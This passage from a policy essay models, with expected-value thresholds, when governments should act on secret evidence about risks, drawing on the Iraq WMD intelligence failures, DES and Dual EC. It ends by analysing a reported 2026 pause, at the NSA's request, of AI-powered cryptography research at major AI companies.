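acting: C + p × (1 − r) × L

Acting is cheaper when:

p > C / (r × L)

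Suppose acting costs 1 and would halve a loss of 50. Acting is then worthwhile if the risk is above 1 / 25, or 4%. A forecaster who puts the risk at 10% expects to save 2.5 by spending 1, and one who puts it at 40% expects to save 10. Both would therefore favor acting, although their risk estimates differ by a factor of four.

| Cost of acting | Threshold | Forecaster at 10% | Forecaster at 40% |
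|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | Act | Act |
| 5 | 20% | Don't act | Act |
| 12 | 48% | Don't act | Don't act |

Secret evidence is most valuable when the decision to act is closely balanced without it. Suppose an official thinks a threat has a 20% chance of being real, and acting would bring a benefit of 25 if it is. A classified report would change that estimate to either 2% or 38%, with equal chances. If acting costs 1, the official would act even without the report and expect to gain 4. Reading the report raises the expected gain to 4.25, because the official would not act at 2%. If acting costs 5, the expected gain is zero without the report and 2.25 with it, so the report adds nine times as much as it does when acting costs 1.

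The advice to replace old encryption belongs in the top row, because the threat from quantum computers already justified it and CIRG's cryptographers recommended it without having assessed the secret weaknesses. A government in that position can argue from public evidence and mention the secret only as a reason to act sooner.

One weakness of this rule is that C, L and r may be harder to estimate than p. Another is that it can erode public trust. A government that acts whenever the risk is just above 4% will be wrong about 24 times in 25. Acting is still sensible if its estimates are right, but people who have seen 20 false alarms may ignore the next warning, which makes acting less effective and raises the threshold.

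### Acting now or waiting for evidence

Governments can also wait and decide later. If the alarm is false, waiting saves whatever cost they couldn't have recovered. If it is true, waiting lets some of the harm through. Assuming that the truth will be known by the end of the wait, a government should act now if:

p / (1 − p) > unrecoverable cost / extra loss from waiting

In the example, acting costs 1 and prevents a loss of 25. If waiting would allow 10% of that loss, or 2.5, the odds must exceed 1 / 2.5 (a probability of 29%) to justify acting now. The table gives the threshold for four cases.

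| | Waiting lets 10% of the loss through | Waiting lets 50% through |
|---|---|---|
| None of the cost is recoverable | 29% | 7.4% |
| 80% of the cost is recoverable | 7.4% | 1.6% |

In the top left case, the forecaster at 10% would wait and the forecaster at 40% would act. In the other three cases, both would act. Making a measure easy to reverse can therefore settle a disagreement that more evidence might not. A temporary limit on who can use a model will usually be easier to agree on than a permanent ban.

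All this assumes that waiting produces an answer. Bengio and colleagues' "evidence dilemma", between acting too early and waiting too long, is much worse if the answer is confidential and may stay that way. For the forecaster at 10% in the top left case, acting now has an expected gain of 1.5. Waiting has an expected gain of 2.15 if decisive evidence arrives, but only 1.25 if it doesn't, because the government then acts late and still doesn't know whether it needed to. Waiting is better only if the evidence has at least a 28% chance of arriving.

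Governments can use regulation to bring more evidence about AI risks to light. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the first aim of AI regulation should be to find, study and discuss the risks. It cites industries such as tobacco, which called for more evidence in order to delay regulation, and proposes 15 goals for rules that would produce or reveal evidence. In *Science* the same year, Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should generate evidence as well as follow it, for instance by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers who act in good faith.

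Suppose a reporting law in the example raises the chance of decisive evidence from 20% to 80%. The best choice then changes from acting now, with a gain of 1.5, to waiting, with a gain of about 1.97. Without restricting anyone's model, the law adds about 0.47, almost half of what the action would cost.

One serious objection to this approach is that companies may avoid tests whose results they would have to report. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, so a company that assesses less has less to report, although it can be fined for ignoring its own published safety policy. Reporting rules can also become a way to postpone harder decisions, a tactic Casper and colleagues complain about. The biggest problem is that only the government receives a confidential report, so nobody else can tell whether officials have understood it.

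### What secrecy did to the case for war in Iraq

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded in a classified estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb later reported that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about these weapons.

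The public had seen a more confident version than the officials had. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the published paper dropped phrases such as "we judge", which presented estimates as facts. The paper also played down disagreement. Specialists at the Energy Department, who knew most about uranium centrifuges, thought that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for rockets. The published paper mentioned that "some" held this view, without identifying them.

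The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came largely from one defector in Germany, whom American analysts could not question properly. He later admitted making it up. Several agencies repeated the claim, but all of them relied on him, just as two reviewers might rely on the same company briefing.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, visited hundreds of sites and found no weapons of mass destruction. If officials had started out 90% sure that Iraq had stockpiles, and inspectors had a 70% chance of finding something if it did, then finding nothing should have lowered the probability to about 73%. That is still high, but an invasion is extremely expensive and can't be reversed, while a few more months of inspections would have cost far less. The British inquiry led by Lord Butler was surprised that nobody reassessed the intelligence as inspectors repeatedly found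 nothing.

Dishonesty alone doesn't explain all this. The Silberman-Robb commission found no evidence that politicians had pressured analysts to change their conclusions. Analysts may have been trying not to repeat the agencies' mistake before the 1991 Gulf War, when they underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. Secrecy kept the evidence from people who might have caught the analysts' errors, although it didn't cause those errors.

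Claims about encryption are easier to check than claims about Iraq were. A few cryptographers with access can check whether a mathematical attack works, and nobody could check a defector's story that way. But the claim that companies could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power is a forecast, and experts can read all the evidence for it and still disagree.

### Making secret claims easier to challenge

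The 2002 Iraq estimate expressed "high confidence" in several conclusions that were false, so stating a level of confidence was not enough. A probability might have helped if it had appeared unchanged in the public version and come from an agency that had checked its earlier probabilities against events. A policymaker who knew that the agency's past reports had overestimated how likely events were, as Stastny and Lehner found for the reports they studied, could have discounted the next one. Publishing the probability would also not give an attacker instructions.

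A second team with full access can do more, as long as it is allowed to publish its disagreement. Suppose a team of analysts raises the alarm for 90% of real dangers and 20% of false ones. If a claim starts at 10%, one alarm raises its probability to 33%, just over the 29% threshold for an action that can't be reversed. If a second, independent team agrees, the probability rises to 69%, and if it disagrees, the probability falls to 6%, so the second opinion determines whether the claim stays above the threshold. The Energy Department was in effect a second team on the aluminium tubes, and it was right, but the public couldn't see how much its opinion should count.

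Governments can also publish totals, as US intelligence agencies have done each year since 2014 for their secret surveillance orders. For AI, officials could publish how many unreleased models they reviewed, how many they delayed and for how long, and how many they rejected. With so few companies at the frontier, people would guess which models were involved, but those guesses would be of little use to an attacker. This is probably the easiest improvement available, and given VandeHei's report, not making it is hard to justify.

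Expiry dates matter because outsiders often can't tell good secret reasons from bad ones until much later. In the 1970s, the NSA helped IBM design DES, an encryption standard, and neither would fully explain the design. Many people suspected a hidden weakness. In 1990, two Israeli cryptographers published a method of attack that DES resisted unusually well. An IBM designer confirmed in 1994 that his team had known about the method 20 years earlier and had kept it secret at the NSA's request. The agency had also wanted a shorter key, which did make DES weaker. In the 2000s, the NSA promoted a random-number generator called Dual EC. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the agency had deliberately built in a weakness.

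A fixed date for release would have settled the argument about DES sooner, and officials who expect their reasons to be published may choose them more carefully. The date should depend on what is being kept secret. For encryption, a government could name the weak algorithms early, because people need to know what to replace, and release the method of attack only when most important systems have stopped using those algorithms. It could publish a hash of the full evidence at the start, so that people could later check that the evidence had not been changed.

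### The pause in cryptography research

The NSA's response to the discoveries went beyond warnings. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. The story, which relied on two anonymous sources, said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November.

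The NSA was also considering stricter rules, under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies would limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses, and the agency would see important findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. If the government required clearances, that would be the most stringent American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when officials tried to control the export and use of strong encryption and eventually gave up.

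Officials want a pause to keep code-breaking methods from being stolen. According to VandeHei, some in the intelligence agencies fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A pause would reduce that risk because an attack can't be stolen before someone discovers it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that these decisions belong to the government and called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue".

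Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, disagrees. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on it. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports care over what researchers disclose, but distinguishes this from slowing the research itself. She argues that encryption became trustworthy because people spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the same point to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, found similar opposition among large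 companies and independent experts.

Much of this dispute comes down to whether a rival is more likely to steal an attack or to discover it. Suppose a practical attack exists, and American companies would find it if they kept looking. There is then a 10% chance that a rival steals it. On the other hand, finding it first lets defenders prepare, which halves the damage if a rival gets it by any route. Taking the full damage as 100, the expected losses are:

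| Chance that a rival finds the attack unaided | Expected loss with a pause | Expected loss if research continues |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 7.25 |
| 9% | 9 | 9 |
| 30% | 30 | 18.5 |

The pause is better only if a rival is slightly less likely to discover the attack than to steal it. Goldwasser and Soghoian in effect argue for the bottom row, and the intelligence officials argue for the top row. Better security at the companies would also change the answer, because it would reduce the risk of theft without stopping research.

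Which row applies depends on how long the pause lasts. A rival has little chance of finding the attack in the first month and a much better chance over a year. Estimates of how far behind China's models are vary widely. One of Reuters' sources mentioned 90 days. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another commentator's estimate of six to nine months, and Mowshowitz's own is closer to 12. Anthropic had already used about two months of its lead, leaving one month on the shortest estimate and ten on the longest.

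Mowshowitz also thinks that a pause keeps defenders from learning what will break and when. The companies are still training better models, so the ability to find attacks keeps growing even though nobody is using it. When somebody resumes, several systems could fail in quick succession. The pause also stops the failed attacks that CIRG wanted to hear about. He still supports letting the government decide, and would accept a pause if the consequences of continuing were bad enough.

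A short pause, unlike an open-ended one, is easy to defend on these numbers, because companies can restart research but can't undo a discovery. The proposed clearances have another drawback, since many leading cryptographers aren't American. One of Reuters' sources warned that some could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

The NSA is also an awkward choice to run this alone because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and seeing new weaknesses first would help it do both. Outsiders can't tell how much each purpose influenced the request for a pause, and the agency's record with DES and Dual EC offers evidence for both.

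The remedies fit this case well. The government could publish its estimate of the probability that a rich adversary will be able to break each common algorithm by a given date. It could let a second group of cryptographers, chosen by someone other than the NSA, read all the evidence and publish whether they agree. It could report how many research projects it has stopped. It could also let the pause lapse after 90 days unless officials publish their reasons for renewing it. Under that rule, Anthropic's pause would come up for renewal in January 2027.
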